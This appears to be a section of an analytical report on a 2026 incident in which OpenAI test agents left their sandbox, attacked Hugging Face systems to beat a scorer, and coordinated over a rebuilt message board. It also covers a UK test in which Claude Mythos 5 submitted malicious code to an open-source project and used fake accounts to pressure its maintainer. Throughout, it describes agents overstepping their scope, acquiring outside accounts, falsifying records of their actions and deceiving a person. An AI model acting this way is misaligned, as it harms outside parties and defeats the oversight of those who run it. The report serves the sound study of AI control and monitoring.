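This explains the behaviour without malice, but the agents understood their task. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, but according to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions clearly limited agents to the intended flaw. Many agents wrote that the attack was out of scope, and one reasoned that it should carry on because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few refused to take part. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried.

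### The incident and the parts of the risk category

The incident is strong evidence of long-range autonomy. For five days, agents divided up work, shared tools and changed plans without a human operator. When one agent's computing budget was running out, it passed its notes to another agent with the same task, and that agent went on to direct hundreds of others, so the project could outlast any single run. The agents did best at breaking into systems, where they could see at once whether an attempt had worked. They did much worse at their actual aim, and never found out that the check they were trying to defeat did not exist.

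Whether this was loss of control depends on the definition. For days, OpenAI neither directed the agents nor knew what they were doing, which fits the European wording. The incident does not meet Bengio and colleagues' stricter definition, because OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day of its alert. It reported that all work with that family of models had stopped by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version still running. OpenAI could have ended the episode much sooner, because its staff had seen the message board in June and let the evaluation continue.

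There was little sign of shutdown resistance in the incident, but nobody ordered the agents to stop during the attack, so it did not test whether they would obey. Some agents risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer. Many of these had concluded that they would fail anyway, so they gave up little, but their behaviour still differs from the pattern in laboratory tests, where models usually resist shutdown to finish their own task. OpenAI thinks the unauthorised cooperation came from training agents to work in teams.

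The agents also did not replicate. There were so many of them because OpenAI had started them. They ran commands on other companies' machines, but the models stayed on OpenAI's. Neither OpenAI nor the investigators reported an agent copying its weights. The agents did show two abilities related to replication, acquiring resources and recovering from countermeasures. OpenAI found that they had used accounts on four other services, one to relay traffic and another to store data. They also rebuilt their message board after OpenAI erased it.

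On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Shutting down a model may therefore not be enough if its successors can read what it wrote.

The incident shows no AI self-improvement. The agents in effect researched how to cheat, but none of that work made a model more capable. The closest link to self-improvement is that OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board existed, so the model may have learned to use such boards during training. Misbehaviour during training can evidently carry over into later work without the developer noticing. However, no agent intended this, and it falls far short of AI systems speeding up AI research.

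### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

Another developer's model did something similar in the same month. The UK AI Security Institute gave seven models a hacking challenge, with internet access and without misuse filters. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that the maintainer rejected the code and that the institute found no harm.

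iTnews reports that after the incident, the institute scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. It is also building real-time monitoring and finer network controls into future tests.

Anthropic left this case to a separate assessment but examined four others. In those four, a testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access and then connected it to the internet by mistake. Claude had some reason to believe that its targets were not real. A wider scan of transcripts found no other case as serious.

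The British case was far smaller than OpenAI's and involved no escape, since the institute had allowed internet access. It was worse in one respect, because Mythos 5 tried to deceive a person, while OpenAI's agents mostly tried to fool an automated scorer.

### How serious a warning

Cotra, one of the investigators, considers the incident a major warning and possibly the last clear one. In her personal view, it went more than halfway from the simple test-cheating of six months earlier to an AI takeover that begins inside an AI company. In late August 2026, she thought agents would probably be able to keep a hidden group of themselves running inside such a company within six months. She told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that concentrating on secure test environments is a "losing battle" because more capable agents with the same motives will keep finding holes.

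Her strongest evidence is that the agents worked on falsifying records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, the record is false in places, though the investigators saw only small, obvious trials. Agents that can falsify records to fool a scorer could also fool the people who review those records. But the investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, and "more than half the way" is an impression based on no agreed scale.

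Others were less alarmed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious. In *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, Hamiel (2026) urged people in cybersecurity to keep the event in perspective. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit systems for nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes are notoriously insecure and that this one was never truly sealed, because the agents could connect to a service outside it.

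Khlaaf's criticism explains how the agents got out, but not why so many joined an attack they had described as out of scope. OpenAI's follow-up test suggests that the setting mattered a lot. When OpenAI gave the models the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. That is encouraging for ordinary use, but it may not be enough with so many agents. A hundredfold drop from 700 attackers would still leave seven, and at Hugging Face one agent's discovery gave hundreds of others a way in.

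The reliability of the investigation is also disputed. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, object that three people had six days to investigate, that OpenAI limited the scope and the dates they could examine, and that they could not use the main model. The dates excluded the first signs in May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that Sol made mistakes and that they could not rule out deception. They add that Sol may have made the agents look better intentioned or better coordinated than they were.

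The investigators' counts are more reliable than their account of motives. OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data, and they estimate that the final set covered over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They also admit that some of their drafting choices reflected a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. An official inquiry would not have that problem. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general asked OpenAI for more details, and that Alabama's issued a subpoena.

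### The training pause

OpenAI stopped all work on the research model and then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had never before paused part of its AI development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", since it was also responding to evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. The incident therefore explains only part of the delay.

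Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In her view, the length of a pause doesn't matter as long as developers give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards. OpenAI decided for itself when it had taken enough time to meet them.

Monitoring was the most obvious gap. OpenAI already had a system for monitoring models' reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, and that the expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. After the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

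OpenAI also changed its training to reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely, and to teach them to distrust instructions from other agents that lack the authority to give them. These changes matter more than stronger containment because they address why the agents tried to escape. Astra's clean record in tests modelled on the breach suggests that the changes may have helped, but OpenAI built those tests around an incident it already understood.
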